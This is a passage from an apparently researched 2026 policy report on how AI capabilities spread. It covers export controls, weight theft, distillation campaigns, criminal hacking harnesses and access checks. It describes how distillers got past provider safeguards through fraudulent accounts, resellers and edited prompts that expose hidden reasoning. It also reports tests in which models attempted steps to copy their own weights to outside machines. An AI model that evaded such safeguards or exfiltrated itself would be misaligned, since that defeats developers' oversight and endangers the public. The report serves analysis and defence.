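or 175 trillion. At 2×10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could train such a model on only 35 trillion tokens. A test based on compute alone would therefore have missed the models that the Chinese government probably has most in mind. Developers choose the number of parameters, however, and ChinaTalk notes that they could design a model to stay just under 2 trillion.

The ranking test is the least predictable. A model can qualify through its overall performance, a specialised ability, its worldwide usage, its safety or the efficiency of its training, and the draft does not name an organisation to do the ranking. Different rankings often disagree, so an exporter may not know whether it needs a licence. A model could also come under control because it did unusually well on safety tests, even though the measure is partly intended to make AI safer. One advantage of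 a ranking is that it adjusts as models improve. Akin explains that the test uses a model's position at the time of export, so a model can drop out of control as better ones appear, whereas a fixed threshold covers more models every year until somebody changes it.

China's expanded export controls are not final. The consultation closed on 15 November, as the state newspaper Global Times confirmed in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026). On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal.

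One part already applies. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any technology on the draft list, even if the export had already begun. 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), a Hong Kong news agency's report, lists the situations that require registration:

- selling ownership of the technology abroad
- licensing technology in China for use abroad
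- transferring ownership or actual control of the technology to a foreign entity
- any other situation that the ministry announces

Exporters must name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its purpose, and estimate the price. Registering an export informs the government but does not license the export. ChinaTalk links the rule on changes of control to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed through a security review. Under the new rules, they could require an export licence for a similar sale, even if the company had moved its headquarters abroad.

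### Hosted use and open releases in the Chinese draft

China's Ministry of Commerce bases its definition of an export on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to official answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). A company that serves foreign customers through an API, a website, an app or online software is not exporting the model, but one that installs a restricted model on machines abroad is. It could get an automatic licence if it installs the model on its own overseas cloud, where the ministry considers the risk easier to control.

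Two details complicate this principle. First, the ministry also exempts "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device, even though the device must hold some weights. It may consider these versions too small to matter, but then the draft would depend on a model's size as well as on whether its weights are transferred. Second, the ministry addressed hosted access only for restricted models. It did not say that foreigners may use a model in the prohibited category, such as one trained on core data.

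New open-weight releases would receive automatic licences, which the ministry says are approved almost as soon as the exporter files. If the final rules keep this, a Chinese developer could need a full licence to share its weights privately with one foreign hospital but only an automatic one to publish them worldwide. The stricter requirement would then apply to the transfer with the lower proliferation risk, since a private recipient may keep the weights secure. Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution that these easier procedures depend on the final text, so developers cannot yet rely on them. That uncertainty may be one reason several developers became more cautious about releases in late 2026.

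Commercial policy helps explain the choice. ChinaTalk sees the controls on leading models mainly as protection for intellectual property, and a hosted service earns money abroad without revealing how the model works. The ministry gives a security reason for other entries, warning that non-state actors could use AI-generated malicious code to threaten national and common security.

### Controlling use or controlling copies

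| | US Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | US order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Closed weights above 10²⁶ FLOP | Two named models | Core technology of models that meet any one of three tests, plus other listed technologies |
| Hosted use by foreigners | Not covered | Covered | Not covered for restricted models |
| Private transfer of weights abroad | Licence generally required | Licence required | Licence required, automatic in some cases |
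| Weights already public | Not covered | Neither model had public weights | Not covered |
| Status in early December 2026 | Not enforced | Withdrawn | Draft, with registration in force |

The American order covered access even when no technology changed hands, but the Chinese draft covers transfers and leaves access largely unrestricted. Under the Chinese draft, a criminal abroad who wanted a model's help to find flaws in a bank's software could open an account with the developer, and only the developer's safeguards could stop him. An order like the American one would block his access, but it would also block the bank's foreign security staff. It would not apply to a criminal who was an American citizen, because export law restricts people based on their nationality, not their purpose.

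The Chinese approach has the advantage of focusing on the transfer of weights, which nobody can reverse. The American approach makes more sense when a model is dangerous if anyone can query it, even for a few days. In that case, though, a government would do better to require stronger safeguards or checks on all users, since its own citizens can misuse the model too. Reddie suggests that governments may eventually have to ask whether laws designed to control things can govern capabilities at all.

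### Weights that are already public

American export rules exclude published technology and software. Harvard Law Review connects this exclusion to the constitutional protection of free speech and access to information, and suggests that Anthropic might have used it to challenge the June order. That argument seems weaker for a hosted model than for an open one. Many people could use Fable 5, but Anthropic had not published its weights. The exclusion fits Kimi K3 much better, because anyone can download its weights.

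China's draft has a similar exclusion for AI technology that has entered the public domain through open release or academic papers. As Akin describes it, the exclusion covers every AI entry, including the prohibited ones. So even a banned hacking tool could apparently fall outside the controls once someone published it, although the authorities might still punish the publisher. ChinaTalk observes that the exclusion also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

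These exclusions have a practical reason as well as a legal one. A licence works because the exporter can refuse to deliver until the government approves, but nobody can withhold weights that are already public. A ban on further exports would mostly burden law-abiding companies, while anyone willing to break it could still find the files.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The most effective chokepoint is the decision to publish, when one developer still holds all the copies. Under China's automatic licences, officials would at least know that a release was coming, but the licences would do little to stop a dangerous one if approval were truly automatic. The American entry on weights would not have helped even if BIS had enforced it, because, as Reddie notes, open-weight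 models were exempt from its licensing requirements.

After a developer publishes a model's weights, governments can still control the chips that large models need and regulate the companies that host the models. The Straits Times reports that Z.AI's models are available through American cloud services such as Amazon's. A government could require such a host to check its customers or remove a model, but this would not affect users who run the model on their own chips.

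Developers that publish weights also keep some of their knowledge private. Most Chinese developers don't release their training data, data preparation methods or training code. Someone who downloads the weights can run and modify that model but may still struggle to build its successor. Export controls on this know-how can therefore slow the spread of the next model even after the current one is public. These controls would apply to people and companies as well as files, through US rules on deemed exports and China's rule on changes of control.

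## How do capabilities leave a closed model without the developer's consent?

A thief who copies a model's weights usually has reasons to keep the copy private, so a government may still be able to stop it from spreading further. A leak makes the weights public, sometimes through people who had permission to hold them, and a government can then only prepare for the consequences. In distillation, the imitator trains its own model on the closed model's answers and never obtains the weights. A government then first has to work out how much capability the imitator gained.

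### Theft and the five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the standard reference on weight theft. RAND, an American research institute, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for the report. It lists 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and seizing a building by military force. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real targets. The report also defines five security levels (SLs), each by the attackers it would probably stop. Every level includes the measures from the levels below it.

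| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login and regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, with checks on copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
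| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Requirements in a draft standard |

SL4 should stop operations that the most capable states can carry out more than 100 times a year, while SL5 should stop rare operations in which a state assigns a dedicated team to one target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to write detailed requirements for SL5, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. A state that badly wanted one company's best model could justify assigning a dedicated team to steal it, so SL4 may not be enough to protect the most valuable weights.

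The hardware limit in SL4 lets a developer keep serving customers while making theft much slower. Suppose a service sends out 100,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, or 3.2 megabits a second. If the hardware allows no more than that, a thief using the entire connection would need 69 days to copy out 2.4 terabytes of weights, during which customers would receive no answers. A thief using 1% of the connection would need 19 years.

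*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 article, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which would not stop a determined state, but this is an outside judgement. The companies' levels are not public, so the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, offers a personal estimate. The speaker adds that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, which would fail even SL2. Anthropic, which uses its own scale, said in 2025 that it had met a standard that protects against most attackers, but not against state programmes that specifically target the company.

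Spies can also steal training know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's method to the techniques that make models better. An employee can give some of them away in a short conversation, so the main defence is to let each person know only part of the work. Protection against the most capable states could require isolated buildings and restrictions on travel and remote work, which would slow the research the company is trying to protect.

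### Leaks and unauthorised access

RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The clear case is Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in March 2023. Even SL5 protection of Meta's own servers would not have prevented that leak, because outside researchers already had the files. In the arguable case, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024 that a model close to GPT-4's performance had leaked.

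*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two other failures. In 2023 a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, on the day Anthropic began releasing the model to selected organisations. The group gained hosted access, which Anthropic could withdraw.

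Neither incident is a confirmed theft of weights. But a lack of public cases would be weak evidence that no thefts had happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew about had never become public.

### Could a model copy itself?

A model with access to its developer's systems might also try to copy its own weights to outside machines. AISI tested models from 2025 and earlier on the separate steps this would take: obtaining money and computing power, removing the weights, starting the copy elsewhere and keeping it running. The best models managed many of the steps, including taking weights from weakly protected systems, but had trouble with identity checks and with keeping a copy running. AISI did not consider these models a credible threat. Success at single steps in a test environment does not show that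 a model could complete the whole sequence undetected against a developer's actual security. Models have become much better at hacking since then, so these results are a poor guide to late 2026. But a large model would still need a rack of suitable chips, and the limits on outgoing data that slow a human thief would slow the model too.

### How distillation works

The imitator first writes a large number of questions or tasks, sends them to the stronger model (the "teacher") and stores the answers. It then trains its own model (the "student") to produce the same answers. For each question *x* and stored answer *y*, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

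loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the next token of the teacher's answer. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. A developer that distils its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to every other possible token, which contain more information. An outsider usually receives only the text.

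A teacher model's written reasoning is especially valuable to imitators because it shows the student model how to reach an answer, as well as the answer itself. Many providers therefore hide or shorten the reasoning, and much of the recent contest between providers and distillers has been over attempts to recover it.

The teacher model can also grade the student model's attempts at a task, and training then reinforces whatever earned high scores. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and it lets the student improve without access to the teacher's own solutions.

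Some developers have reportedly obtained exchanges with closed models without writing the questions themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Anthropic's Claude models over ten days. Customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi received Claude's answers, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Another Chinese company, SenseTime, bought transcripts from middlemen. A provider that looks only for suspicious questions would have trouble detecting either practice, because the questions came from ordinary users.

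### Neither a copy nor independent work

A distilled model has its own weights and often a different design from the model it imitates. Its developer must first train a capable base model with its own chips and data. If each of the roughly 190 million exchanges that Anthropic reported supplied 1,000 tokens for training, the total would be 190 billion tokens, or about 0.5% of the 35 trillion that a developer might use for a model like Alibaba's largest. The distilled model therefore learns most of its language and general knowledge elsewhere. But the exchanges can still have a large effect, because they come late in training and concentrate on skills that are expensive to teach, such as long reasoning and using software tools.

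Distillation transfers the teacher's abilities without its safeguards, because the imitator gets no filters and can discard any refusals before training. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that a distilled model can improve in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either, because better general reasoning helps with almost every task. If outside researchers confirm this, blocking harmful answers will not be enough to stop distillation from spreading harmful abilities.

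Safeguards seem to make it harder to collect a model's answers on a particular subject. According to Anthropic, Z.AI tried to distil hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's protections spoiled the results. Z.AI's staff then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. The least protected of several similar models may therefore determine what an imitator can obtain.

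Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Caixin Global (2026) reports that NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and others defended distillation in a July letter as essential to developing and evaluating models, and asked for narrow legal remedies against unlawful extraction. Training on competitors' outputs also happens outside China. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs, according to an OpenAI announcement cited in Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The dispute is therefore about permission, false accounts and scale.

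### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its September report covered seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
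|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, which The Business Times rounded to "nearly 200 million". Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of them. The companies' totals cover different periods, so they are a poor basis for ranking. DeepSeek's daily rate, for example, was more than three times Moonshot's. Not every exchange became a training example. Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant.

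Anthropic attributed the February campaigns by comparing internet addresses, payment methods, timing and the technical data attached to requests. It says this data led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own systems.

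The links to named staff are stronger evidence than the internet addresses. Chinese developers reach Claude through resellers that control thousands of accounts and mix the traffic of many customers. Anthropic found that some accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so tracing a request to a reseller does not establish who sent it. Anthropic described the identifying data but did not publish it, so outsiders must take much of the attribution on trust. The company also competes with the accused developers and supports the export controls that its findings help to justify.

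Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies, said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy. This support is only partly independent, since OpenAI and Anthropic had strongly promoted the investigation, according to Caixin Global.

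Some of the agencies' details are also hard to accept as stated. The agencies list GPT-5 among the sources that DeepSeek used for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first came out, so the claim could be true only of later versions. The models that Moonshot supposedly distilled include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

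The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But the only distillation case in Anthropic's report that involves its Fable or Mythos models is an attempt by Z.AI, and the report's account of Moonshot mainly concerns Opus. These problems are a reason to be cautious about the claim that distillation is the core of the companies' work, though they do not show that the campaigns never happened.

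Moonshot told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. Moonshot said this before Anthropic's September report, and it could have both improved its design and collected Claude's answers. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that a spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the agencies' accusations an attack on China's progress in AI.

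### How much distillation contributes

The number of exchanges does not measure how much they improved a model. An Anthropic representative, Klein, told Fox News in February that the gains were "substantial" but that the company could not measure them precisely. Anthropic has since said that its own research produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers collected. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, and it described this result only in general terms.

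A fair test of how much distillation contributes would train two copies of the same base model, one on the teacher's answers and the other on an equal amount of good data from elsewhere, and compare their scores. Without the second copy, a researcher could mistake the ordinary benefit of further training for capabilities taken from the teacher.

A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that American safeguards had slowed the company's development and that it had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. This is some indirect evidence that distillation is valuable, since a developer probably wouldn't go to that trouble otherwise. But the reported delays at Chinese developers also have other causes, including the new limits on rented chips. If distillation matters as much as the American agencies believe and the defences hold, the open-weight lag should lengthen in 2027. The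 chip limits would lengthen it too, so analysts may struggle to separate the two effects.

### Defences and what they cost other users

Providers mostly look for patterns across accounts, because a single question rarely reveals distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs that the agencies recommend watching for, including round-the-clock use without the pauses of a human working day, new subscriptions that immediately reach their usage limits, and groups of accounts that behave alike.

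Limits on each account are less effective when requests are spread across many accounts. Alibaba's requests peaked at nearly 3 million a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A legitimate company running an automated coding tool overnight could plausibly make as many from one account.

Even an accurate detector would flag many honest customers. Suppose a provider has 5 million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to distillers, and its detector finds 95% of the distillers while wrongly flagging one honest account in a thousand. It would flag 4,750 distillers and 4,995 honest customers.

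What happens to those 4,995 depends on the response. Anthropic can require suspicious accounts to prove their identity, and it bans those that fail. An honest customer loses time and some privacy but can usually keep the account. The agencies also suggest giving suspected distillers shallower reasoning, or moving them to a weaker model without telling them. Secrecy makes this harder for a distiller to work around, but an honest engineer would get worse answers without knowing it, and might rely on them instead of complaining. Silent measures therefore require much stronger evidence than identity checks.

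Some protections against distillation also affect honest users. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training another model but also makes it harder for customers to find where an answer went wrong. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new programming accounts from changing the instructions or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. Distillers had used such changes to expose the reasoning, but honest programmers may also want to make them, for example to shorten a long conversation.

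Distillers adapt to a single company's countermeasures. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another group. The agencies therefore want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see, because a campaign spread over several services may look normal on each. These measures don't protect models with published weights, such as Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August after training it partly by distillation.

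## What can non-state actors reach, and should policy prevent it or prepare for it?

A company needs chips, data and engineers to distil a model, but criminals and terrorists seldom need to train one because they can use a model that somebody else has built. Officials who want to limit the harm have to know which models such people can reach and how much those models help them.

### Four kinds of access

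Anyone with an email address and a payment card can use some of the most capable models through a public account. The provider's safeguards limit what the account holder gets, and the provider can read the requests.

A user who wants privacy can run a small open-weight model at home. Origo's *Baljós figyelmeztetés* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the Chinese model Qwen3.8-27b as an example. The "27b" in its name indicates 27 billion parameters, which take up 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each and fit in the memory of a good gaming graphics card. The research group Crimson Flare warns that people can disable the safeguards of most such models within minutes, using tools that are easy to find online. Users can also find dozens of models with the safeguards already removed in a single search. Models of this size are well behind the best, so the user gives up some capability.

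The largest open-weight models are more capable but need 9 to 18 data-centre chips. Renting these at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost about $650 to $1,300 a day, which a criminal gang could afford for a short campaign. Many users instead pay a hosting company to run the model, which costs them less but lets the host see their requests.

Restricted models are the hardest to reach. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic has kept Mythos Preview out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive security work. A criminal would have to steal an approved user's access or recruit an insider.

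| Access | What the user needs | Who could notice misuse | Main limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public account | A small payment | The provider | Safeguards and bans |
| Small model at home | A gaming computer | Nobody, until an attack | The model's ability |
| Large open-weight model on rented chips | About $650 to $1,300 a day | The chip owner, who knows the customer but usually not the requests | Cost and technical skill |
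| Restricted model | Approval, or stolen access | The provider and the approved organisation | The approval list |

### Hackers with AI agents

Much of the recent evidence concerns ARTEX, a program that a Chinese security engineer published in 2026 for finding weaknesses in networks. It contains no AI model, so the operator chooses one, as well as the target. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes it as a harness, software that connects a model to tools. ARTEX gives the model a way to run commands, a shared record of discoveries, and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents.

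In October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used ARTEX, mainly with DeepSeek's models, against organisations in at least 14 countries. This is the most widely quoted case, but it is a poor example of non-state use because CrowdStrike attributes the campaign to Vapor Panda, an espionage group that it has tracked since 2021 and links to China. However, private criminals can download the same software.

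A single ARTEX controller directed attacks on more than 200 organisations over 11 days from 17 October, according to a CrowdStrike report quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American semiconductor and defence organisations. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations after breaking in. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) puts the number compromised at about 140, but this includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the intrusion had succeeded.

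Speed was the main change. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, said that an intruder working by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The methods were familiar. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes an attack on a Greek government body in which the operator gave the agent a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory. The agent read mailboxes using authentication keys from that copy, which probably nobody had replaced since. Replacing the keys would have blocked that step, however capable the model was.

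Attacks on South Korean banks in the same period are better evidence about non-state actors. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026) counts at least nine banks that disclosed attacks, or that local media named as targets, after late September. Shinhan Bank reported a leak of data on about 25,000 customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) adds a savings bank whose breach affected 40,000 people.

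CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. It has not tied the attacks to any group it knows, and its *Counter Adversary Operations* page lists the attacker as unknown. Personal details in one AI session pointed to a 26-year-old in Guangdong province, but CrowdStrike cautions in The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* that the available information is not enough to identify anyone definitively.

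The suspect used several companies' models. ARTEX relied mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and the suspect ran GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The suspect also asked Claude for help finding places to sell stolen Korean data. If one company had banned the account, the campaign could have continued on the other companies' models.

Other criminals have taken up ARTEX. Google's threat analysts have seen several groups use it since late August, including extortion gangs, but have found no evidence of hacking without a human in control. On 13 November the FBI warned that people "with minimal technical expertise" could use ARTEX to run complex attacks on several targets at once, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). The engineer withdrew the code on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version still circulate,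 so a harness can be as hard to recall as a model's weights.

CrowdStrike observed about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in only part of October. Better detection may explain some of this rise, because analysts were learning to recognise ARTEX's traces at the time. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such attacks. None of these cases has a comparison group, so nobody knows how many banks the Korean suspect would have broken into without AI.

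Reports differ on which models criminals prefer. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 article from the British defence think tank RUSI, found that most documented criminal use had involved closed models. In November the FBI found that Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common in the attackers' ARTEX installations that analysts had examined. The FBI cited the models' ability, low cost and lack of visible refusals when a user describes the work as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses).

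Both findings can be right. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the misuse they catch on their own services, but no company can report what a model does on a criminal's own machine, so counts of published cases tend to understate the use of open-weight models.

Attackers care about cost because agents read a great deal of text. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents processed about 1.4 billion input tokens. That would cost $140 at an illustrative price of ten cents per million tokens, or $4,200 at $3 per million. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* suggests that the group may have saved money by running models on its own machines.

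These attacks reveal little about what the best current models could do, because the attackers mostly chose cheap models. A stronger open-weight model might get a criminal much further into a well-defended bank, but it might make little difference against an organisation with old keys and unpatched servers.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong and colleagues published a more rigorous test, in a different field, in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models. Those without AI could still use the internet. Together, the tasks resembled the work of building a virus from genetic material. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the main series of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group.

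The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points fewer successes with AI to 6 points more. If the models had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have detected it only about one time in four. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

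The participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial can't show what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. It also has little bearing on trained biologists, who already have the practical skill the participants lacked and might want AI only for planning. But it is good evidence that a model's high scores on written biology questions don't mean a beginner can use it to do the practical work. Crimson Flare warns about unrestricted models but still rates the risk of a chemical or biological terrorist attack as generally very low, because the weapons are hard to make.

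There has been little AI-enabled terrorism to study. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) therefore examine which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to the first major attack. They make nine predictions that events could prove wrong, which is useful because many others in the field warn only that an attack is "possible", a claim no event can refute.

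### Checks on users of hosted models

An AI company can ask new customers for an identity document or a live picture of their face. This makes a ban harder to evade, because a criminal can't just sign up again with a new email address. But Amazon's security analysts have seen attackers get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges by using real-time deepfakes, which put a false face on live video. The same trick might work against an AI company.

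Criminals can avoid the check by using someone else's account. Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's decoy systems recorded a large campaign to steal the keys that programs use to reach hosted models. The thieves used the stolen keys to run AI agents that searched for more keys, so the victims paid for the operation.

Monitoring works best when a request is incriminating in itself. Hacking requests seldom are, because a company's own security staff make the same ones. An attacker can pose as a penetration tester and use a harness to break the job into small steps that look like routine administration. The provider has a better chance of noticing the overall pattern, such as one customer's agents working on dozens of unrelated networks at once, though a security firm with many clients might look similar.

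A vetted-user programme relies more on checking people than on judging their requests. The provider keeps strict safeguards for the public and relaxes them for users whose identity and purpose it has confirmed. It can require approved users to protect their accounts and can withdraw access from those who break the terms. The release of Mythos Preview to selected organisations follows this general approach and lets them look for flaws in their own systems before criminals have a comparable model.

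Vetting favours organisations that the provider already knows. A large bank can easily prove its identity and has staff to act on what the model finds. A rural hospital or the volunteers who maintain a widely used piece of free software may not get access. If the provider adds them, it has more people to check and criminals have more ways in. Outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, for example. Nationality is a poor substitute for vetting, since the American order of June 2026 shut out foreign defenders along with foreign attackers.

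None of these checks applies to a model on a criminal's own machine. RUSI wants Britain to clarify how its investigatory powers laws, which cover surveillance and access to data, apply to open-weight models, and to do so before serious criminals use these models routinely. Police would need evidence from the suspect's computer or from the company that rented out the chips. Criminals' mistakes can also provide evidence. CrowdStrike learned much of what it knows about the Korean bank attacks from session histories and settings that the suspect had left in folders anyone could open over the internet.

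### The case for denying access

Resolution 1540 already obliges every state to forbid non-state actors from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. Pan and Cheng want governments to affirm that this duty extends to the risk of AI helping such actors. Because the resolution binds all states, this approach would avoid having to negotiate a new treaty, which would take a long time and which some countries would refuse to join.

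The resolution fits some uses of AI better than others. A state that bans making biological weapons has already banned making them with AI. The resolution also requires states to forbid assisting attempts to make them, but it is unclear whether a company "assists" a terrorist by publishing weights that he later downloads. The company doesn't know him, and many other people may use the same files for ordinary work. States would probably need separate laws on releasing models. The resolution covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so it gives no basis for restricting a model for its hacking ability.

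Pan and Cheng would also give companies a financial reason to be careful. Alongside their proposed tax on dangerous models, they would let developers earn credit by funding or building tools against weapons proliferation, much as polluters can buy carbon offsets. Governments could reward responsible developers with free trade in chips and put tariffs on countries that neglect the risks. The tariff proposal draws on the economist William Nordhaus, who found in his work on climate policy that modest trade penalties can persuade countries to join an agreement.

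The offsets are the weakest part of this plan, because a developer that pays for research on nuclear inspections does nothing to stop its model from helping someone make a virus. A tonne of carbon removed in one country, by contrast, can cancel a tonne emitted in another, because both affect the same atmosphere.

*Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), published on 17 November by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, considers why policy has not kept pace with the spread of open-source AI among malicious non-state actors. The FBI's response to ARTEX that autumn is a good example of the delay. Its alert came about three months after attackers started using the tool, and five weeks after its author withdrew it.

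### The case for using the delay

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argued in a 2025 essay that non-proliferation is the wrong answer to misuse because the cost of reaching any given level of AI capability keeps falling. A government can watch a dangerous model's developers while there are only a few of them, but once thousands of organisations can build or run an equivalent model, stopping the spread would require very intrusive surveillance of them all. Toner would rather use the time before a capability becomes widely available, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to strengthen society's defences.

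A supporter of denial can reply that this buffer exists partly because companies and governments deny access. Closed models, staged releases and chip controls all make it longer. Toner's argument is compatible with using such measures to gain time. The harder disagreement is about what to do if the time runs out before the defences are ready. A supporter of denial would keep the restrictions and accept their drawbacks. On Toner's reasoning, those drawbacks would keep growing while the restrictions became less effective.

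Her approach also depends on people using the time after an early warning to repair their servers. The organisations that most need these repairs often have the fewest staff to make them.

### How much time did defenders have in 2026?

In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed a large advance in hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute had measured that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, which would put an open-weight model of similar ability between August and November.

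Suppose an approved organisation uses one of the closed models to find a serious flaw in a popular program on 1 May. The program's maker takes 90 days, a common deadline in the security industry, to prepare a fix. The table shows how long two customers would be exposed to attackers with an equally capable open-weight model.

| Customer | Repair in place | Open model arrives 1 August | Open model arrives 1 November |
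|---|---|---|---|
| Installs within 30 days | 29 August 2026 | Exposed for 4 weeks | 9 weeks to spare |
| Installs after six months | 30 January 2027 | Exposed for 26 weeks | Exposed for 13 weeks |

For the slow customer, three extra months of delay would only halve the exposure. Installing patches faster would help more, but that is difficult when there are so many. CrowdStrike counted 415 vulnerabilities, 62 of them critical, in the August 2026 Patch Tuesday, Microsoft's monthly release of patches.

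Even 30 days may be too long. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the fix changed. CrowdStrike (2026) found that groups linked to China had exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of somebody publishing a demonstration. They didn't need a model that could discover such flaws unaided.

By early December the forecast window had passed. In the British and American test in July, just before the window opened, Kimi K3 got about 60% as far through the simulated network attack as the closed models did. Even so, it was already dangerous to a weakly defended company.

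The July result cannot show whether an open-weight model caught up between August and November. Open-weight models may take longer to catch up in hacking than in general ability, because several Chinese developers held back hacking skills or weights that autumn. These developers are denying others access to those skills, but this will last only until somebody publishes a model that has them.

Many organisations couldn't safely wait for that moment anyway. The Korean suspect relied mainly on a cheap DeepSeek model that was probably much less capable than April's best closed models.

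### Repairing software and preparing for disease

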